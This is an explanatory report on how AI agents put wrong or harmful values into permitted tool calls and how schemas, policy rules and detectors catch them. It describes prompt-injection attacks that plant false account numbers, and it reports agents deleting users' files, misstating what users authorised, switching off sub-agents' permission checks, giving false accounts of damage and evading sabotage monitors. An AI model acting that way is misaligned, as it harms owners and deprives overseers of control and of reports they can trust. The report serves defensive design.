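# Harmful arguments in approved AI agent actions, and how well checks catch them

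## Tool calls, arguments and what can be wrong with an approved action

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to act for someone, for example by paying a bill, issuing a refund or deleting files. The model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, that names a function and fills in the values it needs, and the surrounding software then runs the function. Whoever deploys the agent decides which functions it may call. An agent can call only permitted functions and still pay the wrong account, refund ten times too much or delete a folder one level too high, because a single value is wrong. Methods for preventing wrong values or finding them afterwards come partly from AI research and partly from older fields such as payment fraud control, auditing and code review.

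### What a tool call contains

Much agent software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, puts the number of public code repositories tagged as MCP servers at over 14,000, a server being a program that offers functions, or tools, to a model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out how a call proceeds. The software around the model asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the values the tool takes and the form they must have. The model picks a tool and writes the values, the software sends them to the server, and the server runs the function and returns a result for the model to read. With an invented payment tool, the core of such a request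 looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "recipient_name": "Northfield Paper",
      "recipient_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
      "amount": 4180.00,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "reference": "March invoice"
    }
  }
}
```

Each named value under "arguments" is one argument. A schema for this tool might require the account as text, the amount as a number and the currency from a fixed list. Developers can now prevent almost all mistakes at that level. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes a model's output fit a schema, and OpenAI tells developers in its guide that they need not worry about the model leaving out a required field or inventing a value that is not among the schema's listed options. A server can also reject a well-formed value that breaks one of the server's own rules. The MCP specification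 gives the example of an error message for a departure date that is not in the future. Neither safeguard would reject an amount of 4810.00 in the call above.

### Three cases

The rest of this report uses three example cases. In the invoice case, an agent told to pay a supplier's March invoice of €4,180 sends the money to someone else's account, or sends the supplier €4,810. In the refund case, an agent calls a refund tool with €845.00 for an order that cost €84.50. In the clean-up case, an agent is supposed to empty a folder of temporary files, but its delete command names the parent folder, which also holds the finished reports.

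Each case has a reference value, meaning the value the argument should have had, or the range it should have lain in.

| Case | Value in the call | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, account | another party's account | the supplier's account |
| Invoice, amount | €4,810 | €4,180 |
| Refund | €845.00 | at most €84.50 |
| Clean-up | `/data/reports` | `/data/reports/tmp` |

### Approving a kind of action and approving one instance

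An agent can have permission for a kind of action, such as paying invoices, or for a single action with specific values, such as paying €4,180 to a particular account for the March invoice. The two are easy to confuse because both let the agent call `send_payment`.

Designers of online banking had to deal with this difference before agents existed. OAuth is the protocol that lets a person authorize one application to act on their account with another. Its permissions are traditionally "scopes", which are labels for broad abilities such as reading a profile. *RFC 9396*, a 2023 internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, points out that a scope is too coarse to express "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A", and adds a structured record to the request. In its worked example, the record holds the type of action (a payment), the amount (€123.50), and the creditor's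 name and account number. The user consents to those details, and the server that grants the permission and the server that provides the payment service enforce them together.

Agent products offer approval for single calls and for kinds of call, often side by side. OpenAI says in its guide to connecting models to MCP servers that each approval covers one tool call, and that the developer should review the arguments before approving. OpenAI also lets developers skip approvals for tools they list by name. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt about the command `npm test` offers a plain "Yes", which covers that one command, and a "Yes, and don't ask again" for `npm test *`. The second option approves `npm test` followed by any other text, although the user has seen only one command.

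Claude Code's rules can check some argument values, such as by restricting its own file tools to certain paths or blocking a call when a named parameter has a given value. For tools from MCP servers, however, rules in a settings file can match only the server or tool name, and Claude Code skips any such rule that includes a parameter. Users also can't write a rule that allows a call based on one parameter's value because, Anthropic explains, that value wouldn't establish that the whole call is safe. In the invoice case, for example, a payment to the right account would still be wrong if the amount were wrong.

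### What makes an argument harmful

A value in a tool call is a harmful argument if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent has permission to make this kind of call.
2. The value has a valid form.
3. The owner would not have authorised the result.

The owner is the person or organisation whose money, files or authority the call uses. In the refund case, the owner is the shop, not the customer, who may be happy to receive €845.00.

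The second condition separates harmful arguments from faults that software can detect by itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of how agents fail, uses the category "invocation issue" for calls that break the tool's specification through a missing parameter, a value of the wrong type or a tool that doesn't exist. Such calls tend to produce a visible error. Wrong values in well-formed calls seem to be more common, at least in *Agent Seer* (2026), which scored automatically generated tool calls for seven MCP servers. The choice of tool was correct in 77% of records, but only 42% had fully correct arguments. Inaccurate values were the main argument fault in 223 records, compared with 35 for wrong format and 31 for wrong type. These figures measure inaccuracy rather than harm, and many of the errors were in optional settings whose meaning was ambiguous.

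The third condition does not require an attacker. In an example from *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026), a user asks an agent to "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source and the address is real, but the user authorised a different one. The summary goes to the wrong people, as it would if someone had planted the address.

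The definition is harder to apply when an instruction is vague. Suppose the owner says only "clear out the old files". The third condition then depends on what the owner would have answered if someone had shown them the folder and its contents just before the deletion. For a parent folder full of finished reports, the answer is clear. For a folder of two-year-old drafts, the owner may not have thought about it yet, in which case there is no reference value and the agent ought to ask. Ameur and colleagues adopt a stricter rule, under which an instruction that the system cannot resolve authorises only what the request spells out. Such strictness can block sound tasks when people speak loosely. One check in their comparison accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request, and it rejected 16 of 50 sound tasks, all of which referred to a person or a service by a phrase such as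 "my manager". Their own system looked such phrases up in a directory compiled by hand and accepted all 50.

An unusual value may be correct, such as a payment to an account nobody has used before when the supplier has changed banks and the owner knows it. The definition rests on whether the value was authorised, and rarity is only a clue to that. An unauthorised value may also look normal, as €4,810 may for this supplier. Even a checker that compares values with the user's intent can block sound tasks. Ameur and colleagues report that theirs blocked none of 200 ordinary sound tasks but 4 of 50 that they had deliberately made hard.

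An agent may also e-mail the correct customer but include a link to a fraudulent site in the body. That body meets the three conditions for a harmful argument: the agent may send e-mail, any text is a valid body, and the owner would never have authorised this one. Checking it differs from checking an account number, which has one correct value, because many different bodies could be acceptable. Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if changing it can change who receives something, which resource the call touches or what the call can execute. Recipients and file paths are authority-bearing, while subjects and message bodies are content. In their main test, where the checker received a correct statement of the user's intent, none of 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments got through, but 24 of 32 attacks on content and similar fields did. They had put harmful text sent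 to an authorised recipient outside the scope of their work.

Amounts fit neither group well. The change from €4,180 to €4,810 keeps the recipient and the resource the same but costs the owner €630. None of the four tools in that test moved money, so its good result on recipients and paths may not hold for amounts.

### Wrong tools and harmful sequences

A practical test for distinguishing harmful arguments from similar problems is to replace the wrong value with the reference value and check whether this makes the call correct. It does in all three running cases.

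The test fails when the agent has chosen the wrong tool. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposal for finer-grained permissions, describes a user who asks for a summary of a Slack conversation. One message in the conversation tells the agent to find a private document in cloud storage and forward it to an outsider. Changing the arguments can't fix these two extra calls, because the user didn't want either of them. They are also fairly easy to stop, since writing the summary doesn't require those tools. *ToolFence* also describes a "within-tool attack", in which the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a message from elsewhere supplies a different account. Here the agent calls the tool the user expects, as it does in the invoice case.

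Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that each look acceptable. Zavrak gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then e-mails its contents. OpenAI warns of a web page that instructs a model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's e-mail address into a web link. Fetching the link sends the address to whoever runs the site, even if the records tool can only read. This is partly a case of a harmful argument too, because the link is an argument that contains the leaked address. But the link alone doesn't show that the address came from private records. A reviewer needs to see the earlier call to know that, so a check that examines one call at a time will miss it.

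### Measuring a check

A check on tool calls can miss harmful calls or flag sound ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful calls that the check flags. If it flags 45 of 50 harmful refunds, its catch rate is 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound calls that it flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 correct refunds, its false alarm rate is 2%. Interpreting these rates also requires the base rate, which is the share of all calls that are harmful before any check. If 3 in 10,000 refunds are harmful, the base rate is 0.03%, and most flags from even a good check may be false.

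Published tests seldom have a realistic base rate of attacks. Zavrak trained a detector on records of agent sessions, each a series of tool calls, and it flagged 76.9% of the attacked sessions and 10.7% of the sound ones. The dataset held 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 sound ones, a base rate of 86%, which is far higher than a working company would see. The 76.9% and 10.7% figures are still informative, but they aren't enough to work out how many of a company's daily alarms would be real.

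### Why the tool's name is not enough

A permission system that reads only the tool's name must treat the payments of €4,180 and €4,810 alike, because both are calls to `send_payment`. For calls to any one tool, it therefore stops the same share of harmful calls as of sound ones, so its catch rate equals its false alarm rate. Both rates are zero if it allows every call, 100% if it blocks every call, and 10% on average if it blocks a tenth of the calls at random.

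Ameur and colleagues tested 200 altered calls to tools for e-mail, calendars, files and databases, each paired with a harmless version. A list of permitted tools allowed all 400 calls, as did a check that compared the requested action with the tool but ignored the argument values. This outcome was certain in advance because the attacks changed only the arguments and not the choice of tool, so the experiment demonstrates the logic more than it reveals anything new about agents.

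Zavrak's results are closer to an empirical test, because his detector could use any clues it found in the records. He first gave it little more than the tool names, the length of each response and a number computed from the arguments that reveals nothing of their meaning. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random attacked session above a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.64 on tasks that were not in its training data. When it could use the text of the arguments and responses, it scored 0.917. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the attacked sessions all came from one model and the sound ones from eight, so the detector could have learned to recognise a writing style.

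Reading the values also helped least when the attacker had altered only the arguments, the case that matters most here. In one run, the same detector caught 37% of the 57 sessions of this kind, compared with 87% of those in which the tools' responses had been altered too. Simpler classifiers did better overall, and the best-ranked caught 93% at a false alarm rate of 7%, but Zavrak doesn't break down their results by what the attacker altered. His explanation for the 37% figure is that swapping one file path or identifier for another barely changes the text, and the difference can disappear in the ordinary variation between calls.

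## How wrong values get into a call

The attacked sessions in Zavrak's data all involved an adversary, but in public reports of agents damaging files, mistakes are far more common than attacks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 such reports from 2024 to 2026. They traced 130 to a model doing something the user hadn't asked for, and 21 to prompt injection, in which someone steers the agent by placing text in material it reads. Two other causes are less well documented publicly. A tool can change a value after the agent has written it, or the agent can choose a value to serve an aim that the owner doesn't share.

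### Mistakes by the agent

A trading agent named Lobstar Wilde made one of the best documented mistakes involving a wrong amount. Its builder, Nik Pash, wrote a first-hand account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026 he gave the agent a Twitter account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in its name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money.

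Then a malformed message crashed the session, and Pash had to start a new one. He told the agent to read its old conversations. From them it recovered the habit, but not the fact that its wallet already held a large stock of tokens. It had never written that fact to a file. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (cryptocurrency then worth about $320), the agent bought roughly that much of the token and looked up its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It assumed they all came from the new purchase and sent them.

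Estimates of the loss differ because the token was hard to value. Pash puts it at about $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the market price, but says the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) uses the agent's figure of about $250,000. It also presents the case as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction, which doesn't fit Pash's account, in which the agent intended the right transfer but was wrong about what its balance consisted of.

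Units can also cause wrong amounts. If the shop's refund tool takes whole cents, €84.50 is entered as 8450, and one extra zero makes it 84500, the €845.00 in the refund case. Both numbers fit the schema.

An agent may guess a name or account identifier instead of looking it up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Rather than search the staff directory, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

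Many of the best-known incidents involve file paths. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that the new GPT-5.6 model had deleted their files. In an explanation reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said the model had tried to define a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the variable programs use to find a user's home folder. It had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and switched off its protections.

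The case that drew the most attention is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. The investor Matt Shumer reported that a second agent, there to review the work, filled in `$HOME` wrongly during a clean-up and ran a delete command on his home folder. Most of his files were gone by the time he stopped it. OpenAI has since changed Codex so that a deletion command checks its target first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

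A safety check also caused the damage in an August 2026 case reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026). A developer asked Claude Fable 5 for a script to clear out temporary folders that his agents had left behind. Because the script deleted files permanently, the model started a fresh instance to look for dangers in the code, and Anthropic's safeguards then moved the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model tested whether the script would recognise the home folder as off limits, and the script passed. The test was meant to end by deleting its own temporary files, but the model had reused a variable that still held the path of the home folder, so the command erased 700 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, though the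 reported events don't show that the newer one would have avoided the mistake.

Other cases came down to a character or two. In December 2025 Claude Code ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three paths are project folders. The fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's entire home folder, as Claude pointed out in a later diagnosis quoted by Willison (2025). Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that the user had asked only for a clean-up of packages in an old code repository. Similarly, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* reports that a misplaced backslash caused a script meant to remove temporary Python folders to erase a drive. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. It started deleting files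 across the whole C: drive, and he noticed only when error messages appeared for files it lacked permission to delete.

A path can also look right but lead to a different folder. A Windows "junction" is a folder entry that points to another folder, and a deletion that follows one can remove files outside the folder where it started. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports such a case.

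### How often agents fill in values wrongly

None of these incidents comes with a rate. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of GPT-5.6 deletions and called them extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but it didn't say how many tasks ended without one. Zhong and colleagues attribute 27 of their 290 reports to a wrong command or path. This probably undercounts harmful arguments, because another 50 reports are categorized as agents widening the scope of a task. One of those agents was supposed to delete the files it had created but deleted all the project's code, which a narrower path would have prevented. People also tend to post about dramatic losses, so the collection can't show how common small errors are.

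The closest figure to a general rate still comes from *Agent Seer*, in which 42% of calls had fully correct arguments. It is a poor guide to payments because so many of the errors were in optional settings.

An older paper, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents recover from a wrong value. It cut off recorded agent runs partway, added one faulty call and let the agent continue. GPT-4o's task completion rate fell by 2.4 percentage points after a wrong value and 1.9 points after a wrong tool. The rate for Qwen2.5 72B, a model with downloadable weights, fell by 13.0 points after a wrong value and 0.1 points after a wrong tool. The 72B model coped much better than the 7B version when an argument was empty, but hardly better when its value was wrong. The paper's explanation is that an agent can usually see that it has called the wrong tool, but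 tends to trust the response to a call with a wrong value and carry on.

All of these models are now far behind the leading ones, but the pattern recurs in Wang and colleagues' analysis of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about six in ten of all the failed runs. The runs come from existing public collections, and a Claude model annotated them. The analysis covers errors of every kind and doesn't count argument errors separately.

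### False values in what the agent reads

An agent that pays a bill usually gets the account number from the bill itself or an e-mail about it. Anyone who can write to either source can supply a different number. The attacker doesn't need to request a new action, because the agent is already looking for an account to pay. The within-tool attack in *ToolFence* relies on this, as do criminals who write to companies' accounts departments falsely claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed.

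Agents often have to take values from strangers. The stranger who begged from Lobstar Wilde included a wallet address in the message, and the agent had to use it. That address was correct for the transfer the agent meant to make, but the amount, which came from the agent's own wallet, was wrong.

AI laboratories publish test results for prompt injection, and recent ones show low attack success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection, where the hostile text sits in outside material such as a web page, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The earlier figure matches the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For Anthropic's models, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Fable 5, gives results for coding tasks under adaptive attacks,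 in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, adaptive attacks in coding | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
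| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, adaptive attacks in coding | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The two companies' tests differ, so the table can't rank one company's models against the other's. Anthropic's record is also less consistent than these two figures suggest. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly in the card, beneath a reassuring headline. The figures and Simula's finding could both be right if robustness rose in coding and fell elsewhere. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

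These percentages are shares of attempts, and an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through at a 3.77% success rate, and about 330 at 0.21%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist close copies of it. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and bases this test on GPT-Red's attacks. The model may therefore do worse against an attacker who uses different methods.

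A bigger problem with the figures is that OpenAI's definition of an indirect attack doesn't cover the invoice case. OpenAI defines it as malicious instructions in outside content that try to redirect the agent "beyond the user's request". A false account number on a bill isn't an instruction, and paying the bill is what the user requested, so a model could resist every attack that fits the definition and still pay the wrong account.

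### Tools that change or add a value

An agent can write every value correctly and still cause harm if the software that carries out the call alters it. In 2025, security researchers reported that a connector for sending e-mail from agents was copying every message to an outsider. In a case like that, the agent's own record shows a correct call because it lists only the recipient the agent named.

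Zavrak separates attacks that replace an argument from attacks that falsify what a tool returns, for example by changing a safety check's result from true to false. A false result can then put a wrong argument into the next call. If a supplier lookup returns someone else's account number, the agent will use that number in the payment. Of the attacks in Zavrak's main dataset, 7.2% changed only the input to a tool, 11.1% only the output, and 81.9% both. He describes the combined form as the most common in practice, but these percentages come from a test set and don't measure how often attackers use each form against real companies.

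A tampered tool can also do harm without disrupting the user's task. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, hostile tool responses extracted user data from GPT-4o in 86% of attempts, while its task completion rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The model is old, but the result shows why a finished task is poor evidence that nothing else happened.

Software faults can produce output that no agent wrote, even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding program had then issued a final answer itself. The original labellers blamed a different agent for most of these failures. The runs involved no payments, but an investigator who has only the final output could misattribute a wrong payment amount in the same way.

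### Values chosen for the agent's own ends

Training can leave a model with aims that differ from its owner's, and such a model might choose a recipient or a setting to serve them. There is little evidence on this, and hardly any of it concerns arguments. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover behaviour as a whole, so they don't show how often either model chose harmful argument values. OpenAI later cautioned that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other contexts, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test.

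*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, gives a closer example. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around broken permission checks by overstating what the user had authorised. It also started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, at a rate below 0.01%. Starting a sub-agent can be an approved action, in which case the harmful part is one setting in the call. The aim was apparently to finish the user's task, which is quite different from diverting money.

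Counts of "misalignment" need careful interpretation for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues use the label for 76 reports in which the model pursued the wrong objective, for example by deleting tests instead of fixing the code that failed them. Some of these may just be misunderstandings, and the label doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of its own.

### What a checker can find in each case

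Suppose the €4,180 for the March invoice has gone to a stranger's account. The contents of the agent's record depend on the cause.

| Cause | Agent's written reasoning | Account in the call as the agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | may contain the slip | wrong |
| False value in a document | cites the document | wrong |
| Tool alters the call | gives the right account | right |
| Agent's own aim | may leave out the real reason | wrong |

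An honest mistake is the easiest to find in the reasoning, because the agent has no reason to hide it. Lobstar Wilde had just spent about $300 and then sent tokens worth more than a thousand times as much. Anyone who compared the purchase with the transfer could have stopped it. Agents do not reliably catch or report their own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted to the damage in 152 reports. In 68% of these, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. Newer models may be more candid. Digital Applied reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A checker should still work from the calls and their results, and test the agent's summary against them.

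When the false number comes from a document, the agent's reasoning will look sound. The agent needed an account, found one on the bill and used it, so a reviewer who sees only the reasoning and the bill is likely to agree. Pash first suspected an injection but found a mistake, which suggests that it is hard to tell the cause from the transfer alone.

An agent with an aim of its own could also keep evidence of it out of its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting them. Digital Applied cites a sabotage test of Fable 5 in which a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught every attempt, but missed 9.2% of attempts when the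 model stopped writing its reasoning out.

Checking the account number against a separate, trustworthy record of the supplier's details would expose the wrong number, whatever the agent's reasons were. But if a tool changed the number after the agent wrote the call, the number in the agent's log will still match the record, so the check has to use the payment the bank made.

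## Limiting the values an argument may take

A developer can limit the values a tool accepts before anyone compares a payment with an outside record. To do this, the developer sorts each tool's arguments by what they control, writes a schema, adds policy rules (fixed conditions that go beyond the call's form), and applies the schema and rules to the exact call that will run.

### Step 1: sort the arguments

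Ameur and colleagues divide arguments into those that bear authority and those that are content. This division is too coarse for writing rules, partly because amounts fit neither group. Sorting arguments into seven roles covers most tools.

| Role | What it controls | Example | Limit that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | who or what the call affects | recipient account, file path | a list of permitted values, or one folder |
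| Quantity | how much | refund amount | a maximum per call and per day |
| Command | what runs | shell command, database query | a short menu instead of free text |
| Credential | whose authority the call uses | access key, account to pay from | the software fills it in, never the agent |
| Selector | which record the call concerns | order number | the record must exist and belong to this customer |
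| Control flag | how the call behaves | `recursive`, `skip_approval` | one fixed setting |
| Content | text for someone to read | e-mail body, reason for a refund | a length limit, links only to known sites |

Selectors are easy to overlook. An order number moves no money, but it decides which order total a refund rule will use.

The developer then ranks the arguments by how much harm one wrong value could do and whether the owner could undo it. A wrong draft e-mail does almost no harm. A bank transfer to a stranger can lose a lot of money and is hard to reverse, and a deletion without a backup is permanent. The developer should write the first rules for arguments that can do large or permanent damage.

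Changing the tool is sometimes better than writing a rule. If the clean-up tool moves files to a holding folder for 30 days, the owner can recover them when the agent gives a wrong path. If the refund tool takes an order number and a list of returned items and calculates the amount itself, the agent can't enter a wrong amount, though it can still list the wrong items. Similarly, a payment tool can take a supplier number and look up the bank account in the company's supplier file.

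### Step 2: write the schema

Developers usually write schemas in a notation called JSON Schema. One for the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$"},
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500}
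  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern requires "ORD-" followed by six digits. The maximum of 100,000 cents caps a refund at €1,000, and `enum` lists the permitted currencies. The last line rejects any argument that the schema doesn't name, so an agent can't add `"override_limit": true`, which the server might act on. Putting the unit in the name `amount_cents` makes a mix-up of euros and cents less likely.

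Because the same schema applies to every call, the €1,000 cap has to allow the shop's largest ordinary refund, which makes it very loose for an order of €84.50. Account numbers have a similar problem. European account numbers contain two check digits calculated from the rest, so a few lines of code will reject about 99 in 100 numbers that an agent has made up, but will always accept a thief's real account number.

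### Step 3: add rules that use other data

A tighter limit on the refund needs the order's total and any earlier refunds:

```
already_refunded + amount_cents <= order_total
```

Without the first term, an agent could refund the full €84.50 twice. The checker should fetch both figures from the shop's database. If the agent supplies the order total as an extra argument and has misread €84.50 as €845.00, it may well enter €845.00 for both the refund and the order total.

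Rules about file paths often fail because they compare text. The path `/data/reports/tmp/..` begins with the permitted folder, but the two dots mean "one level up", so it refers to the parent folder with the finished reports. The path `/data/reports/tmp-old` also begins with the same characters and is a different folder. A safer check works out the real location first. In Python:

```python
allowed = Path("/data/reports/tmp").resolve(strict=True)
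target = Path(requested).resolve(strict=True)
ok = allowed in target.parents
```

`resolve` follows links and removes `.` and `..` segments, and the last line accepts only a path inside the permitted folder. The deletion tool must also refuse to follow links inside `tmp`, such as Windows junctions.

Some harm comes only from the combined effect of many calls. The AWS post *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that makes dozens of trades in a loop because nothing tracks its total exposure. Enforcing a daily limit requires a running total, but two refunds that start together can both read the old total and pass, even if together they exceed the limit. The checker can prevent this by adding each amount to the total before the call runs and subtracting it if the call fails.

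### Step 4: check the call that will run

A check protects the owner only if it reads the values the tool will use. When a shell command contains `$HOME`, the computer replaces it with a folder name just before running the command, so a checker that reads the original text sees a different target. Software between the agent and the tool may also convert euros to cents or fill in a missing setting. The system should therefore expand variables, convert units, fill in defaults and resolve paths before checking the result, then pass that same result to the tool. If the model rewrites the call after the check, the check no longer applies. A person's approval should also cover those exact values.

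The check also has to run where the agent can't bypass it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product, generally available since March 2026, that runs the rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. The gateway checks only what passes through it, so it won't catch a tool that changes a payment amount afterwards, but a limit enforced by the bank will.

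### The refund and the invoice, layer by layer

Suppose a customer has placed an order for €84.50 and the agent attempts one of four refunds.

| Refund | Whole number | At most €1,000 | At most the order total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "84,50", written as text | fails | | |
| €8,450.00 | passes | fails | |
| €845.00 | passes | passes | fails |
| €84.50, though only a €12 item came back | passes | passes | passes |

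Stopping the fourth refund requires another source of data, such as the warehouse's list of returned items. A rule that limits the refund to the price of those items would reject €84.50 and accept €12, but it would also reject a full refund that the owner wanted to give out of goodwill.

The order-total rule also allows a refund of €845.00 if the agent enters the number of somebody else's €900 order. Requiring the order to belong to the customer requesting the refund prevents most such errors, but not when that customer placed both the correct order and the larger one.

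A rule can reduce the damage even when it lets a wrong value through. When the customer is owed €12, the €1,000 cap permits an overpayment of up to €988, while the order-total rule permits at most €72.50.

In the invoice case, suppose the company keeps a list of 200 suppliers that the agent may pay. The list includes Northfield Paper, which sent the invoice, and Northfield Packaging.

| Payment for Northfield Paper's invoice | Valid account number | Account on the list | Account belongs to the invoice's supplier |
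|---|---|---|---|
| €4,180 to a stranger | passes | fails | |
| €4,180 to Northfield Packaging | passes | passes | fails |
| €4,810 to Northfield Paper | passes | passes | passes |

The list protects the owner more than the second row suggests. A stranger can't collect the money, and a company that the owner already deals with will probably return it. The protection is weaker if the attacker is a supplier or can get an account added to the list, so adding an entry should require at least as much care as making a large payment.

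The third rule depends on where the name of the supplier that sent the invoice comes from. If the agent provides that name too, it can make the same mistake twice, so the name should come from the accounting system. A rule can also restrict which sources a value may come from. The third payment needs a separate rule that compares the amount with the invoice or the purchase order.

### Languages for writing policy rules

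A company with dozens of tools will want to keep such rules in one place and check them in the same way each time. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language in which each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, a rule for the refund could be:

```
allow process_refund
when order_id == "ORD-104482" and amount_cents <= 8450
```

Progent blocks a call if any rule forbids it, even if another rule allows it. It also blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it sends the agent the reason for the block so that the agent can try again.

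Nobody could write a rule by hand for every order, so Progent uses a language model to draft the policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the agent finds that the user's name on Slack is alice, and the model then limits Slack messages to that recipient. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, compares the old and new policies. A revision takes effect at once if it permits only calls that the old policy permitted, and otherwise it needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

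A narrower policy can still be wrong. Suppose the first policy lets the agent pay any account. The model then reads a bill with a false account number and limits payments to that number. Because this change narrows the policy, it takes effect without approval. The policy then blocks payments to the correct account and allows payments to the thief's. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs from the scope of their work.

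*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further concerns about Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people often make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Hostile text in a tool's response may also cause the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver guards against this second problem only if whoever approves policy expansions reads them.

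*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language whose rules have three parts: an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might request the user's confirmation (the response) when a financial transaction (the event) exceeds a threshold amount (the condition). Requesting confirmation suits limits that the owner sometimes wants to exceed, such as the one on returned items.

AWS's commercial product uses rules written in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how easily a rule can differ from its purpose. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, which rejects a refund of exactly $500. The condition doesn't name a unit either. If the tool took amounts in cents, the rule would reject every refund of $5 or more.

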